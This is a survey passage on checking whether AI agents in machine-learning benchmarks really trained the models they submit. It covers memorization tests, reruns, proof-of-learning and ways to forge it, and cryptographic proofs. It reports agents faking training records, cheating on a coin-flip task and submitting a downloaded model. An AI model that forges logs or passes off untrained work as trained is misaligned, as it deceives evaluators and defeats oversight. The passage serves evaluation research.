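An evaluator who has the base model may not need to run the submitted model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that a hidden trigger phrase can often be read from the difference between the fine-tuned weights and the base weights. For one model, the method ranked a piece of the phrase first among 49,152 candidates. Someone who knows the method can suppress this evidence during training, but an agent that wants credit for using the data has no reason to.

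The agent has an incentive to make the mark appear without doing the full training. It could take a finished model and train it briefly on the marked data, which might well leave a trace strong enough to pass. Sablayrolles and colleagues also acknowledge that a trainer who analysed the features would probably find their marks. Honest agents can also fail the test. *Mendata* (2023) presents purifying manipulated data as an attack on this kind of tracing, and an agent that cleaned its data for good reasons might weaken the mark by accident.

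### Comparing training examples with unseen ones

Models usually do slightly better on the examples they trained on, and the evaluator can look for this difference without planting anything. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, measure it for a single example d as

memorization = average loss on unseen examples − loss on d

If the average unseen example has a loss of 3.20 and d has a loss of 3.05, the memorization is 0.15. The average memorization over many training examples should be above zero.

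The test is more useful with a series of checkpoints. Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The model's memorization of each portion of data was highest at the first checkpoint after it trained on that portion, then slowly faded. When they forged checkpoints by blending two real ones, the loss on unseen text looked normal, but this pattern was missing. They needed to test only 1% of the training data to see the pattern, and they estimate that their new tests together take 1.3% as much compute as the training.

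They also used memorization to estimate how much of the claimed data an agent might have skipped. Suppose the evaluator measures how much the memorization of each example rose between two checkpoints, and marks the level below which the lowest 10% of unseen examples fall. Of the examples the model really trained on, perhaps only 1% fall below that level. If the agent secretly skipped half of the data, the share would be

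0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%

The evaluator sees only the 5.5%. Dividing it by the 10% for unseen examples gives 0.55, so the agent skipped at most 55% of the data. In the GPT-2 experiments, this upper limit was close to the true value for honest runs and reliably separated them from runs that skipped even a small part of the data.

The test can't find data that the agent used but didn't declare, because the evaluator doesn't know which examples to try. Choi and colleagues had to retrain parts of the run to find such data. *PoTS* (2025) similarly compares a model with an auditor's own copy at the same training steps. Memorization is also weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is small. The researchers tested only language models.

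The comparison is easier to misread with only the final model. A small model that saw each example once may show almost no difference, even if it was really trained. A borrowed model may show a clear difference if its original developers used the same public dataset. The unseen examples also have to come from the same source as the training data, because otherwise they may be harder.

### Training on more data

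The last test is to run the agent's script on different amounts of data, such as 10%, 30% and all of it. *PRAISE*, a guide to using published models (Achterweust, Groot Nibbelink and colleagues, 2026), notes that performance generally improves with more data until it levels off. A script that relied on a hand-written rule would score the same each time.

This is the weakest of the six tests, because accuracy can fail to rise with more data for many innocent reasons. An easy task may need only a few hundred examples, and a simple model such as a linear regression levels off early. Starting with very little data helps, since accuracy should be lower even on an easy task when the script has only ten examples. Small gains are also hard to distinguish from chance. On 1,000 test items, a rise from 80% to 82% is within the margin of error, while a rise from 60% to 75% is not.

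### Use in benchmarks for agents

No agent benchmark from 2025 or 2026 appears to reset the weights of submitted models or retrain them on shuffled labels. The benchmarks mostly rely on records and hidden scores instead. For example, the audit rules in *RSI-Master* (2026) call for the chain of checkpoints, the training commands and, where necessary, hashes of the weights. The tasks in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) use a secret set of test examples.

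Two projects come close to the shuffled-label test. *BAITBENCH*, by Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), has three tasks. In one of them the labels are coin flips, so without cheating, no model can be right more than about 50% of the time. AI judges decided that agents had cheated in 16.3% of the runs on this task, compared with 82.5% and 72.5% on the other two, which contained a real pattern as well as a shortcut. The coin-flip task tests whether an agent will invent a success when there is nothing to learn, not whether a model that seems to work got its ability from the training data.

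Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, also shuffled real data, but to test an agent's conclusions. They asked a Codex agent yes-or-no questions about 11 datasets, 100 times with the real data and 100 times after shuffling every column separately. The agent answered on a scale from 0 (strong no) to 100 (strong yes). On one dataset it leaned towards yes, averaging 55.8, but its answers overlapped with those for shuffled data by 28%, more than the 20% the researchers allowed. Someone who had asked only once would not have seen this overlap and might have accepted a yes.

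The weight reset takes only one more evaluation, so the work involved can't explain why the benchmarks leave it out. Fu and colleagues already required a file of trained weights in their machine-learning track, so they could have tested each entry by replacing those weights with random ones and playing a few more games.

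## The view that the evaluator should rerun or record the training

An agent can falsify any file that it can write. Asking for more files helps only a little, since an agent in DeltaML-Bench adjusted its log and checkpoint until they met the requirements. Proponents of this view therefore want evidence from a process that the agent doesn't control. The evaluator would either retrain the model from the agent's code or launch the original training and keep the records.

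If the evaluator reruns the training, the agent has to deliver a training procedure that works on someone else's machine. An agent that downloaded a finished model has no such procedure. The evaluator can also discard the agent's weights and judge the ones from the new run, so it no longer matters where the agent's weights came from.

### Contests in which the organisers trained the models

Contest organisers had this problem with human contestants before they had it with AI agents. In *Guaranteeing Reproducibility in Deep Learning Competitions* (2020), Houghton, Milani and colleagues proposed that contests rank learning procedures instead of finished programs. They tried this in MineRL, a contest held each year from 2019 to 2021, in which teams trained a program to find a diamond in the video game Minecraft. The program earned points for each new item it obtained on the way, from 1 for a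 log to 1,024 for the diamond.

*Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) describes the first contest. Thirteen teams reached the final, and each could submit up to five training programs. The organisers trained every submission from random weights for six days, with a limit of 8 million frames, or about 110 hours of play. To keep teams from including a finished model, they cut off network access and deleted all files larger than 4 megabytes, though a small model could have slipped through because 4 megabytes can hold about a million weights. They also changed the game's textures and actions. If every team had made all five submissions, the retraining would have taken 390 machine-days.

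Teams trained their own programs for the opening round, and the three with the highest scores in that round were not among the top nine in the final. Retraining isn't necessarily the reason, since the organisers also checked the teams' code for rule violations between the rounds.

The rules forbade hand-written behaviour, such as switching strategy after collecting a certain number of logs. This was hard to check because retraining leaves such behaviour in the code. A committee had to read the code to look for it, which took more hours than expected.

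The organisers of the 2020 MineRL contest tried to make hand-written rules impossible by disguising the game, as Guss, Milani and colleagues describe in *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* (2021). A program received a list of 64 numbers that encoded its whole inventory, instead of readable entries such as "three planks", and it acted by sending back another 64 numbers. A network that the organisers had trained translated between these lists and the game. A contestant could hardly write "if there are enough planks, build a table" without knowing which numbers meant planks. The organisers also planned to use a new encoding of the actions in the final, according to the contest proposal, *The MineRL 2020 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2021). Many teams responded by sorting the recorded actions of human players into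 groups, often more than a hundred, and training a network to choose among them, so their programs learned from data as the organisers had hoped.

Guss and colleagues write that the disguise completely prevented hand-engineering of actions and features. But it did not prevent all rule-breaking. Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues (2022) mention in a footnote to *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* that the organisers later disqualified the original winner, whose score was above 70 (the next best was 39.55). They don't name the broken rule, but the winning program had been through retraining with disguised data, so evaluators who retrain models still need to read the code.

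In 2021 the organisers added an easier track, which allowed hand-written rules and did not involve retraining. A team called X3 won the strict track with 76.97 points, using a program that the organisers trained themselves, and scored 442.38 on the easier track with hand-written rules for everything except chopping down trees. The winner of the easier track scored 645.55 with a trained network, but the team had designed the actions and rewards by hand and used 2.5 billion frames, more than 300 times the strict track's limit. A ranking by score alone would have put hand-written rules and heavy computing far above the best general learning method.

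### Running an agent's code on a clean machine

Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to AI agents in *PaperBench*. The agents had to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers with their own code. Each agent handed in a folder with one script that was supposed to produce all the results. The evaluator copied the folder to a fresh machine with a graphics processor and ran the script. To decide which results the agent had reproduced, an AI judge then looked at the files this run had created or changed. Numbers the agent had typed into a table during its session earned no credit as results.

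The scripts could run for up to 12 hours but took 5.5 minutes on average, so many of them probably did very little training. The best agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. Starace and colleagues also offer a version of the benchmark in which the judge only reads the code. This cuts the cost of grading by about 85%, but for one agent, the scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with those of the full version. They therefore accounted for about 23% of the variation in the full scores.

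A clean rerun alone won't expose a script that prints invented losses, because the script will print the same losses on any machine. The evaluator should therefore ignore what the script prints, load the checkpoint from the rerun and measure its loss with separate code.

The evaluator also has to block the agent's shortcuts during the rerun. *ReproBAIT* (2026) tested whether agents could rebuild biological AI tools from the papers describing them. On the most complex tool, GPT-5.6 Sol was the only agent whose score did not drop sharply, because it looked up known structures instead of reproducing the tool. If the evaluator had rerun the agent's program with access to the same structures, the program would have looked them up again and reproduced the score.

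### How much two honest runs can differ

Two honest runs of the same script rarely give exactly the same model. One reason is that they can use different random seeds. The seed is a number that determines a program's random choices, including the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

Different hardware can also produce different results from the same seed, because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits after each operation and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Graphics processors keep more digits, but different types split up long sums differently, and training involves an enormous number of sums.

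In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues measured how quickly these differences grow. They repeated the training of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, with the same starting weights and the same order of examples. After one step, the weights from the two runs differed by about 0.1% of the distance between two unrelated models. After a full run of 200 passes through the data, they differed by 96% of that distance. Software settings that force repeatable operations reduced this to 57%, but did not help with a larger network, ResNet-50.

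An evaluator who repeats a whole run should compare scores rather than weights, because scores vary much less between runs. Suppose an agent reports an accuracy of 86%. The evaluator runs the agent's script five times with new seeds and gets 81.2%, 82.6%, 81.9%, 83.1% and 82.2% on the same test items.

1. The average is 82.2%.
2. The standard deviation is 0.72 points.
3. A sixth run should fall within 2.78 × 0.72 × √(1 + 1/5) = 2.2 points of the average, 95% of the time. (The factor is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough idea of the spread.)

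The range is 80.0% to 84.4%, so a claim of 84% would be plausible, but 86% is not. The agent might reply that it reported the best of 20 seeds. That would be poor practice, and it would explain a score of only about 83.5%, since the best of 20 runs is typically 1.9 standard deviations above the average.

Five runs are much better than two. If two runs had shown the same spread, the range would extend 11 points either way and would hardly ever rule out a false claim. A claim can fall outside the range even if the agent didn't lie, because the agent may have carried out a step by hand and left it out of the script, or the evaluator's machine may have a different version of a library.

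### Proof-of-learning

Repeating a long run five times is expensive. Jia and colleagues proposed a cheaper method called proof-of-learning, in which the verifier repeats only short segments of the run. Each segment starts from a saved checkpoint, so the differences between machines have little time to grow. The method works as follows:

1. During training, the agent saves a checkpoint every k steps. It also saves a list of the examples in each batch, hashes of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate.
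2. The verifier checks the starting point. If the agent claims to have started from random weights, a statistical test compares them with the distribution they should have come from. If the agent started from an existing model, that model needs a proof of its own.
3. The verifier chooses a segment, loads the checkpoint at its beginning and trains for k steps on the listed batches.
4. The verifier measures the distance between the resulting weights and the next saved checkpoint, and accepts the segment if the distance is below a tolerance.

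The tolerance must be larger than the difference between honest runs of k steps and much smaller than the distance between unrelated models. In the one-weight example, an honest record would contain the values 0 and 0.05, and a verifier who repeated the step would also get 0.05. An agent that had copied a model with w = 3 would have to record a jump from 0 to 3, which no single training step would reproduce.

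The test of the starting weights is quite sensitive. ResNet-20 failed it after an average of seven training steps, when its accuracy was still close to chance. An agent therefore can't easily pass off a trained model as a lucky random initialization.

Training ResNet-20 for 200 passes through the data takes 78,000 steps. Saving one checkpoint per pass divides the training into 200 segments, and because the network has only about 270,000 weights, the checkpoints take up about 216 megabytes in total. Checking 20 segments takes a tenth of the computing used for training.

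How likely those 20 checks are to find a forgery depends on how much of the record is false. If the agent forged a tenth of the segments and the verifier chooses at random, each check has a 90% chance of missing, so the chance of finding at least one forged segment is

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88.

If a tenth of the training segments were false, 44 random checks would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one. But an agent that copied a model might need only one false segment, the one where the weights jump to the copied ones. If that is one segment out of 200, 20 random checks have only a 10% chance of finding it. Jia and colleagues therefore recommend checking the largest changes in each pass through the data instead of random ones, because such a jump would probably be among them.

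### Forged records and the replies

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a proof would take at least as much work as training the model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues soon disputed this in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021). They showed that someone who has a finished model and its training data can produce a record that passes verification, and that producing it takes much less work than the original training.

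Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, defended the method against these attacks but not against forgery in general. They could not get one of the attacks to work. Another worked only when checkpoints were far apart and the tolerance was generous, which the verifier can prevent by demanding more frequent checkpoints. But they then produced their own forgeries, which worked with many settings and took even less computation. The paper's eight authors include all seven people who proposed proof-of-learning, so the method's inventors agree that the current version is not secure.

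Researchers trace the risk of forged training records to two features that make verification practical. The verifier has to tolerate small differences between the record and the rerun, because honest runs differ, but a forger can hide false steps within that tolerance. Checking only the segments with the largest weight changes saves computing, but a forger who knows this rule can influence which segments are checked. Choosing segments at random would avoid the second weakness, though it is a poor way to find a single large jump in the weights. Nobody has proved, either, that having the final weights doesn't make it easier to construct a believable training history for them.

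Fang and colleagues suggest modeling more accurately how honest runs differ from each other, and having the agent commit to its data and checkpoints before it can adjust them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed robust proof-of-learning as unsolved. Choi and colleagues' memorization tests catch several known forgeries, but they depend on a model temporarily fitting the examples it recently trained on better than others, which may not always happen.

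Commitments would be fairly easy to use in a benchmark. The evaluator could choose the seed and the data order after receiving the agent's code, and the training program could send out a hash of each checkpoint as soon as the checkpoint is saved. This should make it much harder to fake a training history from a finished model. But an evaluator with that much control over the run could probably also launch it.

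### Getting two machines to agree exactly

The tolerance would be unnecessary if two machines always produced identical weights. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) presents a method that achieves this. A trainer, who may be dishonest, trains the model, and an auditor repeats the training on a different type of graphics processor.

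The trainer and the auditor both calculate with extra digits and round after each layer of the network, which removes most of the small differences. Differences can remain when a value is close to a rounding boundary. If one machine gets 2.4999 and the other 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3, and the runs begin to diverge. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded such values, and the auditor follows the record when its own value is close to the same boundary.

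The trainer and the auditor then each arrange the hashes of their checkpoints in a Merkle tree, where each hash summarises the two below it and the top one represents the whole run. If the top hashes match, the runs were identical. If they don't, the auditor works down the tree to find where the runs first differ, which takes at most ten comparisons for 1,024 checkpoints. A judge can settle the dispute by repeating only that segment.

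Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on three types of graphics processor. They trained ResNet-50 (23 million parameters) from scratch and fine-tuned GPT-2 (117 million), and the weights matched exactly in both cases. The method made training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. Storage is a bigger problem, because the rounding record for ResNet-50 takes about 91 megabytes per step. The full run of 100 passes through the data would produce about 7 terabytes, even though the auditor needs only about 25 corrections per step.

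A dishonest trainer could record false rounding directions, but this gives them little influence. They can choose only among models that were trained with the agreed data and settings and differ in a few roundings.

A benchmark can avoid most of this trouble by using the same type of processor for both runs. Srivastava and colleagues got identical results when they repeated a run on one type of processor with the same software, seed and repeatable operations. Such settings did not help Jia and colleagues with ResNet-50, so the evaluator should first run a known script twice and compare the hashes.

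### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof of training removes the need to repeat the run. The trainer produces a mathematical proof that a given procedure, applied to given data, led to the submitted weights, and the verifier can check it without seeing the data or the weights. The procedure is public, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out.

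Producing the proof is the computationally demanding part. Most early systems handled only simple models. In 2023, Garg and colleagues needed 72 seconds and a 350-megabyte proof for one pass of logistic regression, the kind of model in the one-weight example, over about 262,000 data points. Srivastava and colleagues trained and audited the same model in 7 seconds.

In 2024, Abbaszadeh and colleagues extended such proofs to neural networks with a system called Kaizen, which they tested on a simplified image classifier with 10 million parameters. The proof was only 1.36 megabytes, but a single training step on 16 images took 22 minutes, compared with 6 seconds for training and auditing by the method of Srivastava and colleagues. One pass through 50,000 images requires 3,125 such steps, which would take almost 48 days with Kaizen and about five hours with the other method.

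Researchers have since developed proofs of training for more kinds of models. *ZKBoost* (2026) covers XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, and *zkLLMPoT* (October 2026) proposes a more efficient proof for large language models. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), proving training is still much harder than proving that a finished model produced a given output, because training is long, often random and involves far more computation. The survey also describes ZkAudit, a system in which the trainer first proves how training produced the weights and can later prove answers to an auditor's questions about the data without revealing the data.

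Even a perfect proof shows only that the stated computation took place. An agent could train a useless model on random labels and truthfully prove that it had done so. The evaluator therefore has to compare the hash of the data in the proof with the hash of the data the agent was supposed to use.

These proofs are most useful when a company wants to keep its data or weights secret. The evaluator of an agent usually supplied the data and will receive the weights, so there is little to hide, and repeating the training takes far less compute than producing a proof.

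A third option is a secure processor that signs a statement about the program it has run. NVIDIA's H100 offers this, with some loss of speed. Srivastava and colleagues warn that someone who extracts the signing key from even one such processor can undermine the whole scheme.

### Launching the run instead of repeating it

An evaluator can get much of the same assurance by separating the agent's experiments from the run that produces the scored model. The agent experiments in its own workspace within the allowed time, then submits its training code and any data it has made. The evaluator copies these to a clean machine, removes all checkpoints except the permitted starting model, disconnects the machine from the internet, sets the random seed and starts the training. The evaluator's system records the time, processor activity and files opened, stores the final weights and scores them on hidden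 data.

Atinafu and Cohen's runner already worked much like this, and so did the final of MineRL's strict track.

In *1GC-7RC*, Kampa, Deuser and colleagues (2026) only partly adopted this approach. They gave seven agents seven tasks, such as classifying images and forecasting temperatures, and ran every combination five times, for 245 runs. Each agent had between 40 and 120 minutes per task on one A100 processor, with no internet access. The agents had to train their models from scratch in every task but one, where they could use two ready-made networks.

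The agents started the training themselves, often with ten or more scripts in one session, so the evaluator did not control the run that produced the weights. The evaluator recorded the agents' commands and output, enforced the time limit and scored the saved checkpoints outside the workspace with a clean copy of the evaluation code. The team then checked the logs and files for broken rules. These records and scores are much better evidence than an agent's own log. Of the 245 runs, 239 ended with a model that the evaluator could score.

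Even when scoring happens outside the workspace, the evaluator needs the agent's code to rebuild the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made legitimate use of this in a task that involved labelling every pixel of an image. Its model ran each image through the network three times, once unchanged and twice flipped, and averaged the predictions, so the evaluator unknowingly scored the average. An agent could put a hand-written rule in the same code. Four of the seven tasks also used validation data for the final score, so the agents could measure their progress on the examples that determined it.

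Strict technical requirements can also exclude honest work. In three runs, Claude models sped up training with a standard tool that changes the names of the weights in the saved file. The evaluation code then failed to load the trained models, although they worked. Agents should be able to test the loading step before they submit.

An evaluator who launches the training run can still miss some problems with the submission. A hand-written rule inside a class called LogisticModel will run just as well on the evaluator's machine, and so will a script with a small set of copied weights pasted into it. Training examples supplied by the agent may contain test questions. To catch these problems, the evaluator still needs to read the code, reset the weights or rerun the script on altered data.

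The costs of the various options differ enormously. The table assumes that the agent's final training takes three hours on one processor.

| What the evaluator relies on | Extra computing | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own records | Almost none | The agent may have forged them |
| Proof-of-learning, checking a tenth of the segments | 0.3 hours | A forgery may fit within the tolerance |
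| One run that the evaluator launches | 3 hours at most | Rules or copied weights may be hidden in the code |
| Five runs with different seeds | 15 hours | The same, although a false score is much easier to spot |
| A cryptographic proof at Kaizen's speed | About 660 hours | The data may be worthless if the evaluator doesn't check them |

The second row leaves out storage, and the last assumes that Kaizen's 220-to-1 disadvantage would hold for other models. Launching the run can add almost no cost if the agent leaves its final training to the evaluator instead of doing it first.

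For short tasks like those of Kampa and colleagues, the time a rerun takes is a weak excuse for not doing one. One pass through all seven tasks takes at most seven hours, so repeating all 245 sessions in full would take at most 245 processor-hours, or about ten days on one machine. PostTrainBench has 84 ten-hour runs for each of the strongest agents, and repeating them all would take 35 days per agent. The final training is usually only part of a session, though, so rerunning just that part would take less time.

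An evaluator who can't repeat every training run has to choose which ones to check. MineRL retrained only the finalists, which is sensible when the aim is to find the true winner. But an evaluator who wants to know how common fake training is should pick runs at random, because rerunning only the top entries would give little information about the rest. If 30 random reruns reveal no fakes, the true rate is probably below 10%.

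## Whether a good program without trained weights should count

Hand-written programs did well in CATArena and on MineRL's easier track, and a user might sensibly prefer one to a weaker trained model. An agent asked to do machine learning might therefore submit such a program instead. One view is that the method doesn't matter as long as the program works. The opposing view is that a test of the ability to train models doesn't measure that ability if the agent avoids training.

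### What agents achieve without training

The best evidence for the first view comes from *Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026). Weng maintains software that runs game environments and wanted a lightweight automatic player for testing it, because running a neural network in every test took too much compute. Weng gave the job to the coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.4, and told it not to train a neural network. The agent wrote a program, ran it, studied logs and videos of its failures, edited the code and tried again. Weng calls this loop "heuristic learning".

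In the Atari game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. An early version of the program predicted where the ball would land and scored 387. It kept the ball in play, but in a loop that hit no new bricks. The agent added a rule to aim slightly off-centre after a long spell without points, which raised the score to 507. A correction for fast, low balls raised it to 839. The agent then relaxed the off-centre rule late in the game when the ball was close to the paddle, and the program reached the highest possible score, 864, in all three games.

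Weng then ran the same loop on 57 Atari games, with two kinds of input (the screen image or the console's memory) and three repeats of each, for 342 runs. Scores are scaled so that 1 is a human's level. After about a million game steps, the agent's programs had a median score of 0.32 with images and 0.26 with memory, both well above PPO, a standard method of deep reinforcement learning. At around 10 million steps, two versions of PPO had higher medians, 0.88 and 0.92, against 0.81 and 0.59 for the agent's programs. Weng also gives a median of 1.18 for the agent's best of six runs on each game, but says this does not replace a strict comparison.

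The agent also wrote programs for two simulated robots. Its program for the four-legged Ant averaged 6,006 over five runs, and its program for HalfCheetah averaged 11,837. Weng puts both results in the usual range for deep reinforcement learning. The Ant program began as a rhythmic gait that scored 2,292. Most of the later improvement came from planning. Before each step, the program tries small changes to its next movements in a physics simulator and uses the best one.

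This planning makes the comparison less even than it looks. One version tested 48 plans of 8 steps each, so it simulated 384 steps for every step the robot took. Five runs of 1,000 steps added 5,000 steps to the recorded total, but the total leaves out the roughly 1.9 million steps simulated during those runs. Weng also acknowledges that the step counts leave out the computing the agent used to read logs, watch videos and write code.

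Weng admits that programs without trained weights have limits, most clearly in perception. A program for the shooting game VizDoom could find enemies by looking for patches of certain colours, but Weng cannot imagine an agent recognising the photographs in ImageNet with plain Python and no neural network. Long sequences of actions are also difficult. In the exploration game Montezuma's Revenge, one run scored 400 points by replaying a fixed route of 86 moves, which Weng does not count as a general solution.

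Other researchers have found similar strengths. Kuang, Rong and colleagues (2025) used language models to refine Python programs that were competitive with deep reinforcement learning on Atari games. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) reported stronger results in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*. They gave Codex with GPT-6 Astra the source code of 16 simulated tasks, and its programs beat a standard reinforcement-learning method on 15 of them. In one task, where the player must find a key and open a door, the agent needed 1,789 steps to reach an 80% success rate, while DreamerV3, a method that learns to predict its environment, needed 400,000. The agent did as well or better without the source code on eight of the 16 tasks.

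Agents can also compete with human programmers. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 12 games and 1,920 archived programs from a university contest. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote programs that took first place in six of the games. Agents reached the top in five of the six games with the shortest rules, but in only one of the six with the longest.

### NetHack since 2021

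Hand-written programs beat trained models well before AI agents could write such programs. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest to play NetHack, a dungeon game in which the player must descend through some 50 levels, fetch an amulet and return without dying. Entrants could either train a model or write a bot by hand, and hand-written bots took the top three places. No entry came close to winning the game, and the top bot's median score of 5,300 was only just above a beginner's, but it was nearly three times that of the best entry in the neural-network category.

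Hambro and colleagues attribute the gap to the length and complexity of the game. A programmer could write a strategy such as "find Minetown" as a block of code and add facts from players' guides. A network had to learn long plans from rare rewards, and nobody knew a good way to give it the information in the guides. Even RAPH, the team that won the neural category, trained a network only for fighting and wrote the rest by hand, including the rules for when to fight.

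Trained networks then improved, partly by copying the bots. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023), in *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, trained networks on games played by the winning hand-written bot. Networks that learned only from recorded games beat the median score of earlier purely neural players by 127%, and networks that could also practise beat it by 25%. But making the networks larger was not enough to match the bot's score.

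More recent work mostly combines code with trained models. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) gave 14 language models a library of 78 coded skills, such as exploring a level or fighting a monster. On average, the deepest level the models reached rose from 1.2 to 2.9, and the cost of a game fell by 86%. Two small language models trained by reinforcement learning improved their depth 7.2 times as much with the skills as when they chose every keystroke. Even GPT-5 with the skills remained far from winning.

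Agents can now write such tools for themselves. *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) let agents play ten games at a time and revise their own code and notes between batches, without changing the language model's weights. Over 40 rounds, Claude Opus 5.5 raised its average score from about 2,000 to about 6,000, while five other models showed no reliable improvement. The 6,000 isn't comparable with the 5,300 from 2021 because it is a mean instead of a median, and because every game used a Valkyrie, one of the easiest characters, whereas the contest rotated through all of them. Claude played the games itself with the help of its tools, so this is not a case of a program winning without a trained network.

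### Why some evaluators insist on training

People read scores on training tasks as a sign of how well agents can do AI research. An agent that trains models well might help build its own successors. A clever program that plays Breakout without trained weights shows programming skill, which is useful but isn't what these tests are meant to measure.

Agents also rarely choose to train a model, so a task that leaves the method open may reveal almost nothing about whether they can. In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let agents control simulated robots however they liked, whether by steering them directly, writing a control program or training a network. A coding agent sorted 1,489 of the attempts by method and labelled only six as training.

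One task suggests that this preference can hurt performance. In a football match, each agent controlled two humanoid robots joint by joint. When Wang and colleagues provided a graphics processor, a training library and an example of training, agents trained a network in 17 of 20 attempts and won four matches, all with trained networks. Without these aids, they wrote walking gaits by hand and won none of 20. GPT-6 Astra won 10–8 with a trained network and lost 3–13 with a hand-written gait. The two versions of the task differ in several ways, so the results don't show that training alone made the difference. When agents had full access to the simulator, they also won some matches without a graphics processor, but in each of those wins they reused the opponent's walking network.

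Hand-written rules can also fail on tasks that need fine movement or adaptation to messy data. When Zhang and colleagues gave agents only recorded data from a simulated robot hand, the agents' programs averaged 17.4, compared with 34.8 for a network trained to copy the recorded actions. An agent that avoids training on an easy task may therefore fail on a harder one, even if it scored well on the easy one.

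The last objection is that users need to know whether they have a program or a trained network, because they may maintain it for years. Zhang and colleagues tested programs written for a player who sees a 7×7 patch of a grid. When the patch shrank to 5×5, success on four tasks fell from 100% to between 0% and 1%. One rewrite by the agent brought it back to at least 98%. This repair is easy for someone who knows there is code to rewrite, but a user who believes the program is a trained network might collect new examples and run a training script that has no effect on it. Rewriting doesn't always work, either. In a StarCraft battle, shortening the units' sight cut one program's win rate from 85% to 4%, and the rewritten version won 2% of the time.

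A false description also deprives the user of the main advantage of hand-written rules. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) points out that behaviour stored in network weights is hard to understand or to change one rule at a time. One of the StarCraft programs, by contrast, contains a line that makes certain units retreat when an enemy comes within 2.8 map units. A user can change that number, but only if they know to look for it.

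### Three separate questions

The two sides often misunderstand each other because they don't separate three questions: whether the program is good, whether the task allowed the method, and whether the agent described its work truthfully. The answers can differ, as these cases show. The second and third cases are hypothetical.

| Case | Is the program good? | Was the method allowed? | Was the description true? |
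|---|---|---|---|
| Weng's Breakout program, in the original experiment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same program, openly described, in a contest for trained models | Yes | No | Yes |
| The same program, described as a trained network, in a contest open to all methods | Yes | Yes | No |
| The finished Qwen model that Kimi K2.5 submitted to PostTrainBench | Yes | No | Yes, in its script |
| A network that an agent trained as instructed but that plays badly | No | Yes | Yes |

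Each failure calls for a different response. A user shouldn't deploy a bad program, whatever its origin. A good program that broke a benchmark's rules should get no credit there, but its author can still use it elsewhere. A false description is a reason to doubt everything else the agent reported, even if the program is excellent.

Only the third case in the table is pseudo-machine-learning, because it is the only one where the agent presents something untrained as trained. An evaluator who calls every heuristic a fake accuses honest agents of lying, but accepting every heuristic that works means ignoring the rules of the task and may mean ignoring a lie.

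### How the wording of the task decides

Whether a method is allowed depends mostly on the instructions. Suppose an evaluator gives an agent one of three versions of a Breakout task.

| Instruction | Hand-written rules | Network trained on data of the agent's choice | Network trained on the supplied data |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Maximize the score" | Count | Counts | Counts |
| "Train a model to play" | Don't count | Counts | Counts |
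| "Train this network on these recorded games" | Don't count | Doesn't count | Counts |

If the instruction is "maximize the score", the evaluator needs only a good test on games the agent hasn't seen, run with the evaluator's own copy of the scoring code. The games should include some randomness so that a memorised route is less likely to work. Weng's Atari runs left out "sticky actions", a setting that adds randomness by sometimes repeating the player's last move. If the evaluator also wants to compare efficiency, it should include simulated steps and the agent's own computing in the count. A downloaded network can also pass, unless the instructions forbid it. The eight game and simulator tasks in *EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) use a similar test. Agents develop strategies over many rounds of play, and a hidden evaluation outside their workspace scores what they submit.

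A task to "train a model" requires the same test, plus evidence that the agent ran a training procedure and that the resulting parameters determine how the program plays. The evaluator can rerun the training script, then separately reset the weights and remove the hand-written rules to see how much each contributes. Logs and checkpoints are weaker evidence than these checks.

People could still disagree about what counts as training under this wording. In one task with recorded data, the agent used by Zhang and colleagues fitted a kernel ridge regression, a formula whose coefficients come from the data. This is a trained model, even though it involves no neural network or reinforcement learning. Weng's programs are a harder case, because the agent kept the changes that raised the score, much as evolutionary search does. A practical test is whether the delivered files include a procedure that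 can turn new data into new parameters without the agent's help. A finished Breakout program with fixed rules has no such procedure, so it should not count as a trained model, even if the agent learned a lot while writing it.

The task "Train this network on these recorded games" requires the most evidence, because a well-trained network may have started from other weights or learned from other data. The simplest way to rule this out is for the evaluator to launch the final training run from the supplied weights and data. If that isn't possible, the evaluator can compare the resulting network with known models, check whether it learned a pattern planted in the recordings, or retrain on altered data.

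The instructions can also forbid training. Weng's did, so an agent would have broken the rules if it had secretly trained a network and copied its weights into the program. To catch this, the evaluator would have to look for unexplained tables of numbers instead of a missing training loop.

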